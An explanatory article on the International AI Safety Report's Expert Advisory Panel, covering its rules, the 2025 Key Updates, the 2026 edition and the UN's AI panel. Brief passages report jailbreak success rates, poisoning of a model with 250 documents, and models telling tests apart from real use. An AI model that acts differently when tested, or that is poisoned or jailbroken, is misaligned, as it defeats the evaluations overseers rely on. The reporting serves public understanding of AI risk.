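# The Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report: the 2025 Key Updates and the 2026 report

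## What the panel is and the rules it started with

The Expert Advisory Panel is an international group of experts and officials who advise the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The Report synthesizes existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. "General-purpose AI" means models and systems, such as those behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired the Report from the start. The participating countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominate one member. Members comment on drafts but do not write the Report, and Bengio can publish it without their approval.

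### From Bletchley Park to the second report

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 1 November the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, in which they committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", the most capable models of the day. The next day they agreed to support a report on the subject. The founding document is the summit chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023). In it the UK named Bengio as Chair, promised to set up a secretariat, and announced an advisory panel of representatives from the countries at the summit "and other partner countries". New Zealand, which is not on the summit's list, later had a seat. The brief for Bengio and his colleagues was to summarise existing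 research without doing any new research, and to publish before the next summit. They were not to recommend policy or regulation.

Three months later, on 1 February 2024, the UK government announced the panel and published its rules. The announcement, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also renamed the project the "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety". The present name dates from the first full edition.

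An interim report came out in May 2024, ahead of the AI Seoul Summit, where states resolved to support future reports, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The full edition was due in the last quarter of 2024, but the writers stopped work on 5 December and it came out on 29 January 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. Two shorter Key Updates, each on one set of developments, came out before the next full edition. The first appeared in October 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report*, and the second on 25 November, the date on the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) linked it to the AI Impact Summit,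 which India hosted later that month.

### Who produces the Report, and who appoints them

The UK government commissioned the Chair, who appoints the writing team and the Senior Advisers. The writing team consists of independent researchers who draft the text. The Senior Advisers are prominent researchers whose original task was to give the writers direction and support, and they now review drafts too. The 2026 advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

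The panel's members come from governments and international organisations, and the rules leave the choice of person entirely to those bodies. The panel is the only expert group whose members the Chair does not choose.

The Secretariat runs this process. Its staff work at the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal with which Bengio is affiliated. They recruit the writers, convene the panel, collate its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. The UK therefore has a nominee on the panel, like any other country, and also has civil servants who help collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. It is hard to judge from outside whether this gives the UK any extra influence. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it mattered to him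 that the government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it.

The Expert Advisory Panel is separate from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a United Nations body with a similar name. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, and it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

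### The 2024 procedures, step by step

The panel's powers come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 short paragraphs subtitled "principles and procedures". The Chair and the panel agreed on these rules, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page for the first full edition. They must have done so early, since the government published the rules on the day it introduced the panel.

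Each nation at the Bletchley summit could nominate a representative to the panel, and so could the UN. The OECD joined later. The procedures set no qualifications for nominees, and governments sent both professors and civil servants.

The panel should then meet at least twice while a report is being prepared. The Chair presides, and members give feedback on drafts. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked members for comments that first helped shape its scope and later addressed the full draft, which suggests two rounds of feedback.

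The Secretariat then collates the comments and coordinates the edits. One principle of the 2024 procedures is that the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality, but the procedures do not require anyone to publish the comments or explain how they were handled. Readers of the finished Report cannot trace a change to the member who requested it, which makes the panel's influence hard to measure.

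Where members disagree about the content, the Chair and the Secretariat try to bring them to consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. He has final authority over the Report's scope, who writes it and its content, including the wording of the final version. The editions describe the arrangement a little differently. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report*, the first full edition, that the independent experts writing it, led by the Chair, had "full discretion over its content". It is debatable how the Chair's final authority fits with the writers' collective discretion, but on either account the panel has no share in the decision.

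Finally, members see a near-final version. Any member who still disagrees may have that view noted in a footnote or appendix of the Report. This is the only power a member can exercise without the Chair's consent. The procedures do not give this right to the writers or the Senior Advisers.

The procedures don't provide for a vote at any step. No member or group of members holds a veto, and the finished text can be published without any government adopting it. When the UK government announced the rules, it said that they drew on best practice in initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The drafters chose to leave that part out. By contrast, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper on the website of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes an Advisory Council for the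 UN's scientific panel on AI. The council could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final version by consensus if possible and by two-thirds if necessary. The stated reason for the power to amend was to encourage "political buy-in".

A government that has approved a text will find it awkward to disown the findings later, but the scientists may have to bargain over sentences to get that approval. Under the 2024 procedures, the scientists do not have to bargain, and no government is committed to anything. The interim report and the first full edition both carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any of the governments that supported it. A country's name in the list of contributors therefore means only that its nominee had the chance to comment, and is not evidence that the country accepts what the Report contains.

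The February 2024 announcement quoted Bengio as saying of the report that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing", but the rules published that day did not allow them that much. Later descriptions are more careful, and by 2026 the contributors' page stated that the panel had provided "technical feedback only".

### The dissent rule in use

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, was the only panel member to use the right to a printed objection in the interim report of May 2024. The page headed "Differing views", near the end of the report, has two entries, both from him.

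Seoighe's first objection was to the tone, which he found "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open. But he worried that the language could still leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

In the second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He wanted the assessment to take both a technical and a "socio-technical" perspective, the latter including the people and institutions around a system, and to cover the range of possible regulatory approaches as well as technical fixes. He also asked for attention to human rights assessments carried out before developers build and deploy a system, and called their absence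 "a significant omission".

One entry is about tone and the other about coverage. Neither disputes a finding, and Seoighe did not ask the writers to withdraw any claim about capabilities or the likelihood of a particular harm. Noting a view was optional, so the other panel members did not necessarily agree with the text, and the page probably records less disagreement than existed. A member might have won a change during drafting, or lost the argument and decided that a printed objection was not worth the trouble. According to the interim report, its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

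The table of contents of the first full edition, published in January 2025, lists no "Differing views" page. Perhaps the extra months of work settled the objections, or nobody used the option. The rule also allowed dissent in footnotes, so the missing page does not prove that there was none.

Bengio had excluded companies from the review of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and had taken comments from only a few civil society organisations. He opened the review of the full January 2025 report to both, and its acknowledgements list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among others. The panel's government nominees were now one of several groups of reviewers, though still the only one with a right to a printed dissent.

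### A mandate renewed without new rules

The sections of the 2024 procedures on organisation and disputes, which contain everything described above about the panel, apply only to "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The principles and procedures "should be reviewed and updated" before any further report. Panel membership was to be re-evaluated after each AI Safety Summit, and the Secretariat was to explore how reports might continue beyond 2024.

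On the web page for the January 2025 edition, the UK government announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still lists Bengio as Chair and a Secretariat from the UK institute and Mila. According to the report, its mandate comes from the Bletchley summit.

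No revised version of the panel's rules appears to have been published. The page for the panel and its procedures, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), has a change log with two entries. One records the original publication on 1 February 2024, and the other, from 4 July 2025, reads "List of expert advisory panel members updated." By then the first full edition was five months old and a second was in preparation. The new list, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, includes a task that is not in the 2024 procedures: members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This line is part of a description of the panel and does not change how members comment or what happens when they disagree.

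The Chair and the panel may have agreed new rules privately, but it seems more likely that they kept the central provisions of the old ones. The government's July 2025 web page still referred readers to the 2024 document and said that dissenting views could appear in the Report. The 2026 edition repeats two of the old provisions almost word for word, saying that the panel "advises the Chair on the content of the Report" and that the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Its account of the review process does not mention the minimum of two meetings or the option of a printed dissent, so the government's web page is the only evidence that those two provisions still applied.

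## The two Key Updates of 2025 and the panel's part in them

In the weeks between the end of writing and the publication of the first full edition, the AI company OpenAI shared test results for a new model called o3. It did much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It was too late to cover these results in the main text, so Bengio added a two-page Chair's note to the edition that the UK government published. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He added that readers should bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers assessed its risks.

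Bengio wrote the note in the first person. The 2024 procedures allowed him to add it without the panel's agreement, and the edition does not show whether members saw it beforehand.

### Why a yearly report was too slow

A Chair's note could cover eight weeks of news, but the next full edition was a year away, so the Key Updates were introduced to cover developments in between. In his foreword to the January edition, Bengio had already written that governments needed access to current science to keep up with a fast-moving field, and had mentioned "future publications".

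*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) made the case for the Key Updates on the day the first one appeared. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had been new in January, and their implications were uncertain. By October millions of people used them every day. The article also argues that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving. If that is right, regular updates are useful even to someone who follows the news.

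Bengio also called the first update "a bridge" to the full report due in early 2026, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The shorter cycle did not eliminate the lag. According to the same press release, the leading score on one programming test had risen from over 60% to over 70% since the text was finalised.

### A new writing team

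By then, Stephen Clare, an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Carina Prunkl, who works on the ethics of technology at Utrecht University, were joint lead writers. They had replaced Sören Mindermann of Mila, the scientific lead of the January 2025 edition, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, its lead writer. Mindermann and Privitera stayed on to advise Bengio during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

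The turnover also extended to the writers. The second Key Update's reference list credits the first to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and at least fourteen other writers. All fourteen went on to work on the 2026 report, but only five had been in the writing group for the January edition. Panel members who had commented on that edition were now dealing with a largely new team.

### October: capabilities and risks

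The first Key Update, on "capabilities and risk implications", appeared on 15 October 2025. It is about thirty pages long with references, while the January edition had more than 200 pages without them. The Key Update found that AI had kept improving, mainly because developers were training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answered. Making the models larger had mattered less.

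The update's most striking figures were for software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the leading systems solved over 60%, up from about 40% at the start of 2025. With a 50% success rate, the best systems could complete tasks that would take a human over 2 hours, up from 18 minutes. In their article, Bengio and colleagues give a starting point of about 40 minutes in January 2025, so the update was presumably counting from an earlier date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from about 5% to about 25% during the year. Results on office work were much weaker, and in one simulation of customer service the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of their tasks.

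Those findings date from October 2025. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved.

The pages on risk required more judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI did so because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The writers called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". Much of it came from the companies' own documents, which are marked with an asterisk in the reference list. Panel members could not check a company's account of its own safety tests as easily as they could look up a benchmark score.

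### November: safeguards and rules

The second Key Update came out on 25 November, 41 days after the first, and covered technical safeguards and risk management. By then, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced a "Frontier AI Safety Framework", a policy on how the company will test and control its most capable models. That was more than double the number at the start of the year. The update could not establish how well the frameworks worked, but it cited a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly and had done worst at securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

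AI models had become better at resisting attacks, but skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could compromise a model. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the industry leaders.

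This update dealt more directly with government policy than the October one. It describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, South Korea's Basic Act on AI and a reporting scheme run by the G7 and the OECD. The EU, China, South Korea and the OECD all had nominees on the panel, so members received a draft that discussed rules made by some of the bodies that had nominated them. The EU's nominee, Juha Heikkilä, works at the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, which published the code. The update states explicitly that this part is descriptive and that policy recommendations are outside its scope.

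The same passage has a small citation error: the reference for China's framework leads to SB 53, a Californian law on AI developers. Either no reviewer noticed the error, or it was introduced after the review.

### Traces of the panel's work

Sources in their own countries link two panel members to the updates. *Second key update to the AI Safety Report*, a news item from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), says that the centre's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, "contributed to the report" as the German government's appointee. The Australian government's *First key update* (2025) names Liming Zhu as Australia's representative on the panel. Zhu is a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. The government's page for the November update also names him, and both pages attribute the writing to "independent experts". Neither DFKI nor the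 Australian government explains what the two men commented on, or whether the writers changed anything as a result.

Panel members probably did not write the updates. The second update cites the first with a shortened author list, which names Bengio and sixteen writers, omits some names, and ends with Ya-Qin Zhang, a Senior Adviser. No panel member is among the names shown, though some could be among those omitted. Library catalogues do list panel members as authors of both full editions, so a panel member's name in an author field is poor evidence that he or she drafted anything. In its 2024 procedures, the UK government promised "shared credit as contributors" to the writers and Senior Advisers, but not to the panel.

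No public source appears to give the date of a panel meeting about either update or the amount of time members had to comment. It is also unclear whether the old minimum of two meetings applied to Key Updates.

The references in each update set a rough limit on how long the panel had to review it. The first update draws on results from August 2025, so members had at most about eleven weeks with anything close to the final text. The second cites papers from October, which leaves less than eight weeks. Members may have seen earlier drafts, and the two reviews may have overlapped. The time for comments was probably a good deal shorter, because the writers also needed to respond to comments and prepare the text for publication. Panel members could have met twice in that time, but written comments on a thirty-page paper would have been easier to arrange.

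### From "nominated" to "technical feedback only"

The four publications describe the panel in different ways.

| Publication | Description of the panel | Members' names |
|---|---|---|
| First full edition, January 2025 | Nominated by the governments of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | In print, with each member's institution |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | "Provided technical feedback only"; endorses no policy | On the Report's website |
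| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Same as in October | On the Report's website |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Advises the Chair on content; "provided technical feedback only"; endorses no policy or regulatory approach | On the Report's website; only countries and organisations in print |

The UK government had earlier written on its web page for the interim report that the panel had "overseen" the work, a larger role than the 2024 procedures allowed.

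The publicity for the updates used stronger language than the updates did. Both press releases from Bengio's office described the Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations", and in their article Bengio and colleagues wrote of the "backing of 30 countries". Governments at Bletchley agreed to support the making of a report, but a reader could easily take "backed" to mean that they accepted its contents. The office changed the sentence for the 2026 edition, and in the version PR Newswire carried, the Report "is backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" with nominees from those countries and organisations. The new wording is more accurate, though "backed" is still an odd word for people who only gave technical feedback.

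The new description from October may be no more than a clarification. The panel had never been able to approve the text, and the Report had never recommended policy, so a careful editor could have added both statements without any change in the panel's work. The removal of the names also has an ordinary explanation. The UK government withdrew its own page for the January edition because the Report had moved to a separate website, where new editions would appear. Membership also changes between editions (Australia and the Philippines had no nominee in July 2025), and a web page is much easier to correct than a published report.

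Another plausible motive for the new sentence is to protect the governments. The January edition named serving officials a few pages before its disclaimer, which did not mention policy. Civil servants whose names appear in a document about AI regulation may have to defend it in their own country. The new sentence makes it easier for them to take part, especially in an update about the rules of particular jurisdictions. But it cannot have been written for the November update alone, because it was already in the October update, which was about capabilities.

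The wording could also reflect a narrower role. Ciarán Seoighe's 2024 objections were about tone and coverage, which few people would call technical. If the Secretariat had asked members in 2025 to raise only technical points, comments like his would no longer have been welcome. The word "only" is the best evidence for this reading, but it is weak evidence. The 2026 edition keeps the older, broader statement about advice on content, and no revised rules have appeared.

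The wish to clarify and to protect governments is enough to explain the change between the two Key Updates, and is a more likely reason than a smaller role for the panel. The Secretariat's instructions to members, or the comments members sent in, would settle whether the role also shrank, but neither is public.

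## How the 2026 report was reviewed, narrowed and used

Bengio and colleagues finished planning the 2026 report in July 2025, so they must have drafted much of it while also producing the two Key Updates. Panel members probably had three texts to review within about half a year.

### Who read the drafts, and in what order

Specialists from outside the project read the early drafts. The writing team then sent a consolidated draft to the panel, the 24 Senior Advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers and Bengio considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". The writing team, led by Bengio, jointly kept "full discretion" over the content.

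The acknowledgements list 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations and 70 informal reviewers, so one panel member's comments were a small part of the feedback the writers had to consider. Several of the civil society organisations, including AI Forum New Zealand, the Israel Democracy Institute and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, come from countries with a seat on the panel. Panel members may have suggested them, which would have given members some influence beyond their own comments, but the report's account of its process does not include who chose the reviewers.

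By the time there was a consolidated draft, the writers had settled the structure, selected most of the evidence and heard from the specialists. A panel member could still correct a description of their country's laws, point to missing research or object to a sentence that sounded too confident, but getting a new chapter added would have been much harder. Decisions about what to cover were made during planning. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the main one followed "extensive consultation", but he did not name the people he consulted. Panel members were probably among them, since their comments had helped to shape the scope of the interim report in 2024. If so, they may have had more influence before the writing started than they had as reviewers.

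Neither the panel's comments on the 2026 report nor a list of the changes they led to appears to be public. The table of contents has no section for dissenting views. The writers acknowledge in the introduction that contributors "differ on some points", but they don't identify the points or the people. As with the 2025 edition, a footnote could still contain a member's objection.

Panel members may not have seen every passage before publication. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, but its reference list includes a December 2025 technical report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, so the writers were still adding material within about two months of publication. Under the 2024 procedures, members were promised a look at a near-final version, but the 2026 account describes only the review of the consolidated draft.

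The report is also inconsistent about whether panel members count as writers. The introduction describes a "writing team" of over 100 experts that includes the panel, but the process page puts the team at just over 30 members and lists the panel among the reviewers. The recommended citation names 32 panel members as authors. The process page best fits the statement that the panel gave only technical feedback, and the broader use of "writing team" is probably loose wording.

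### The narrower scope

The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, this makes it narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the report. First, he said rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in ineffective measures if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is worst where there is the least scientific evidence, and the writers wanted to concentrate on those areas. Second, he said a narrower report would complement the work of others, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, instead of repeating it.

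The founding documents also offer some support for the narrower scope. The Bletchley Declaration drew attention to the particular risks of frontier AI, and the UK originally commissioned a report on frontier AI, so the new scope is closer to the first brief than the 2025 edition's was. However, the declaration also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so a supporter of the broader scope could cite it too.

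There are good arguments against the change. Bias and breaches of privacy already affect people, and a government that relies on the Report as its main scientific source now has to look elsewhere for information about them. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee in 2024, had asked for more on human rights and the social setting of AI systems, but the 2026 edition moved in the other direction. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in his foreword that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential, though he did not criticise the edition's scope. These concerns have little to do with frontier AI capabilities. He listed concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews, but the table of contents has no section on it.

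The new boundary is not very tidy. The report still covers fraud, fake intimate images, the labour market and the effects of AI companion apps, although much of this harm does not require the most capable models and the report describes some of it as well documented. A strict reading of "emerging risks" would have excluded more. The writers seem to have kept the wider social effects that they thought could become much larger as AI improves. That choice is defensible, but it makes the exclusion of bias and privacy harder to explain by the definition alone.

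Depth is the stronger of Bengio's two reasons. The other, avoiding duplication with the UN panel, concerned future overlap, because the panel had no members when the 2026 report came out and published nothing substantial until July.

### Scenarios, forecasts and findings

Bengio presented the new scenarios and forecasts as a way to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes. The section on capabilities by 2030 includes four scenarios from the OECD, which run from stagnation to faster improvement. Progress might stall if developers run short of data or energy, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The OECD also has a seat on the panel, so its nominee was reviewing a draft that contained the OECD's own work. The team worked on the capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. The writers also added key challenges for policymakers and a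 list of evidence gaps to each section.

The main finding was that AI had continued to improve, but unevenly, and that safety measures had not kept up. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The October Key Update gave a longer figure, but for a lower success rate. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated attackers were already using AI in their operations. Models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a developer's tests could miss a dangerous capability. The writers judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control. They found no effect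 on overall employment, but did find signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 people. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026, nine days after the second edition of the Report came out. The UN's account of the meeting records that the United States had asked for a recorded vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports an objection to the panel as an overreach of mandate. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes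 Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The UN panel's 40 members are responsible for producing an annual assessment, whereas the Expert Advisory Panel comments on other people's drafts. The UN panel is therefore closer to the Report's writing team, except that governments appointed its members by vote. Governments could nominate candidates, but no country can have more than two members. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

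Governments do not approve the text of either the Report or the UN panel's findings. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and no council can amend them, although the Oxford paper had proposed giving a council that power. The panel presents its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all UN member states, whereas no standing body is obliged to receive the Report.

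Only one person appears both on the UN's *Panel Members* page and among the Expert Advisory Panel members in the 2026 report's citation. He is Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. There are other links between the two projects:

- Bengio chairs the Report, and the UN panel's members elected him co-chair, with the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, on 3 March 2026.
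- Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are Senior Advisers to the Report and members of the UN panel.
- Amandeep Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, is on the Expert Advisory Panel and coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

The two groups share few members, so the UN panel is a largely independent second group. But those few hold senior positions, so they could easily agree on which group covers what.

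The UN panel's first publication, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. It includes environmental effects and human rights, and so covers part of what the Report dropped. Copyright and bias are not in the titles of its seven subject areas, although it may discuss them under other headings. It still overlaps with the 2026 report, since both cover trends in AI capabilities, the economy, security, human autonomy and the management of AI.

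The two reports share a central argument. The UN panel warns that by the time evidence is clear it may be too late to act, which is half of the Report's "evidence dilemma". According to Xinhua, Bengio also said in the press release that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Agreement between the reports adds somewhat less confidence than it would if they had different chairs.

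### The India summit

The Report had official support at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which ran from 16 to 21 February 2026. The British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in his foreword that it would be "showcased" there, and Vaishnaw, a minister in the host government, also wrote a foreword. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that he did not expect treaties, but that summits helped countries coordinate informally. He also said, as a researcher and not as Chair, that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

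The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade posted in full, does not refer to the Report. It is mainly about access to AI, economic growth, skills and energy, and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". A short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of voluntary industry-led measures.

The first list of endorsers has 87 countries, the EU and one UN fund. It includes the United States, which is absent from the 2026 report, and all but two (Nigeria and Türkiye) of the 29 countries with a nominee on the panel. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian information portal, gives a later total of 91. Nearly every government that helped review the Report therefore endorsed, two weeks later, a statement on AI that did not openly draw on it.

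The omission probably had more to do with the summit's agenda than with the quality of the Report. The declaration takes note of several other documents by name, including a charter on access to AI and a playbook on workforce training, but these were tied to the summit's themes. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a continuing official shift away from frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to deploy models that exceeded them. In New Delhi they promised to share information on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. The United States explicitly rejected global governance of AI, which would have made strong language on the subject difficult to agree on.

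The Report thus concentrated on frontier risks just as the summit moved away from them. This focus seems justified, because governments have more need of a separate source on risk when a summit with heads of state and the leading AI companies produces a declaration without the word "risk". A broader edition, with more on inclusion and access, might still have been easier for the delegates to use. It is hard to tell from the declaration whether delegates used the Report in their discussions, because it records only what governments were willing to sign.

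### Other uses, and promotion at home

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes more direct use of the Report, taking its research proposals from it and from other recent frameworks. It sets out areas where scientists from several countries agree that more work is needed. The two projects are not fully independent, because Bengio and three of the Report's Senior Advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, sat on the consensus's 14-member steering committee.

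Since July 2025 the UK's description of the panel has included sharing and promoting the findings at home, but there is little public evidence of members doing so. The clearest example is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page whose printed date is evidently a year too early. It summarises the findings, again names Liming Zhu as the panel member, and credits four Australian organisations that contributed: the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. The page does not show what Zhu himself did to promote the Report, and members elsewhere may have briefed ministers or colleagues in private.

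### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, the February edition is the latest, and there appear to have been no Key Updates since. On a page revised in June 2026, the Australian government still describes the November 2025 update as the second of two. Both 2025 updates were out by the end of November, so the team has either slowed down or changed its plans. The UN panel intends to publish thematic briefs on fast-moving issues, which would serve much the same purpose as the Key Updates. This may have reduced the need for more updates, though no one seems to have given it as a reason.

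Bengio is the most recent Chair on record, and the UK government is the most recent host. The Secretariat still had no long-term international home by February 2026. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the second edition, which is Crown property. The UN panel is not an obvious successor, because it has its own secretariat and its own report to write, with the next one due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

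The summits that have set the Report's timetable also lack a permanent structure. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note that hosts have come forward for the summits through 2028, but the series still depends on an ad hoc secretariat and each host's preferred agenda. They call for a more durable secretariat and for technical meetings that would protect the work on frontier AI. Five of the 14 authors, including Bengio, worked on the 2026 report as Chair, writers or Secretariat staff, so people close to the Report evidently see the problem. The next summit is in Switzerland, which has a nominee on the panel. All the earlier editions came out shortly before a summit, and a third would fit that pattern if it appeared in time for the Swiss one.

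## Who sat on the panel, and the absence of the United States

The panel changed much less than the writing team did. Between January 2025 and February 2026, 25 members kept their seats, seven seats passed to new members, and the United States went from one seat to none.

The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, names 33 members, one each for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The UK government's notice of 4 July 2025 lists 31 names and two vacancies. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed the nominating countries and organisations without saying whom each had nominated. The members' names appear only in the suggested citation at the back, among those of all the other contributors. The citation includes 32 panel members, which matches the number of nominating countries and organisations. The panel that the UK government announced in February 2024 also had 32 members,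 but it included the United States and did not yet include the OECD.

| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Jonathan Collas (by elimination) |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Aoife McLysaght |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
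| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Vacant | Leandro Angelo Aguirre |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | No seat |
| The other 25 seats | Same members | Same members | Same members |
| **Members named** | **33** | **31** | **32** |

Four of the 2026 names are not on either earlier list. The Australian government names Fox as its representative for the first edition, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Zhu for the second. McLysaght is Ireland's Government Science Advisor, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Prof Deirdre Ahern appointed to new National Science Advice Forum*. Aguirre is a deputy commissioner of the National Privacy Commission, the Philippine privacy regulator. That leaves Collas for France, the only unmatched seat, though this match is the least certain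 because it rests on elimination alone.

Kerema was not new to the work, as she had been Kenya's nominee for the interim report in 2024.

Bengio and colleagues had finished planning the 2026 report by the time of the July notice. The members for Australia, France, Ireland and the Philippines joined the panel after the notice, so unless it was out of date, they probably had no part in deciding what the report would cover. The notice does contain at least one mistake, since it lists Kyoung Mu Lee, a professor at Seoul National University, with the Nigerian nominee's job title.

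Most of the Key Updates writing team had not worked on the January 2025 edition, but the 25 panel members who stayed had all served on the panel for it and could have told the new team what earlier reviewers had objected to. Seoighe, the only member known to have used the right to a printed objection, was among those who left, though nothing suggests that the objection and the departure are connected.

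### Officials, academics and executives

More than half of the 2026 members worked for a government or an international organisation. The affiliations below come mostly from the July 2025 notice, so a few may have changed by February 2026.

- **Governments, their agencies and the EU (15):** Canada (Mona Nemer), the EU (Juha Heikkilä), Ireland (Aoife McLysaght), Israel (Ziv Katzir), Italy (Andrea Monti), Kenya (Mary Kerema), New Zealand (Gill Jolly), Nigeria (Olubunmi Ajala), the Philippines (Leandro Angelo Aguirre), Saudi Arabia (Fahad Albalawi), Singapore (Denise Wong), Switzerland (Christian Busch), Türkiye (Ahmet Halit Hatip), the United Arab Emirates (Noora AlMalek) and the United Kingdom (Chris Johnson).
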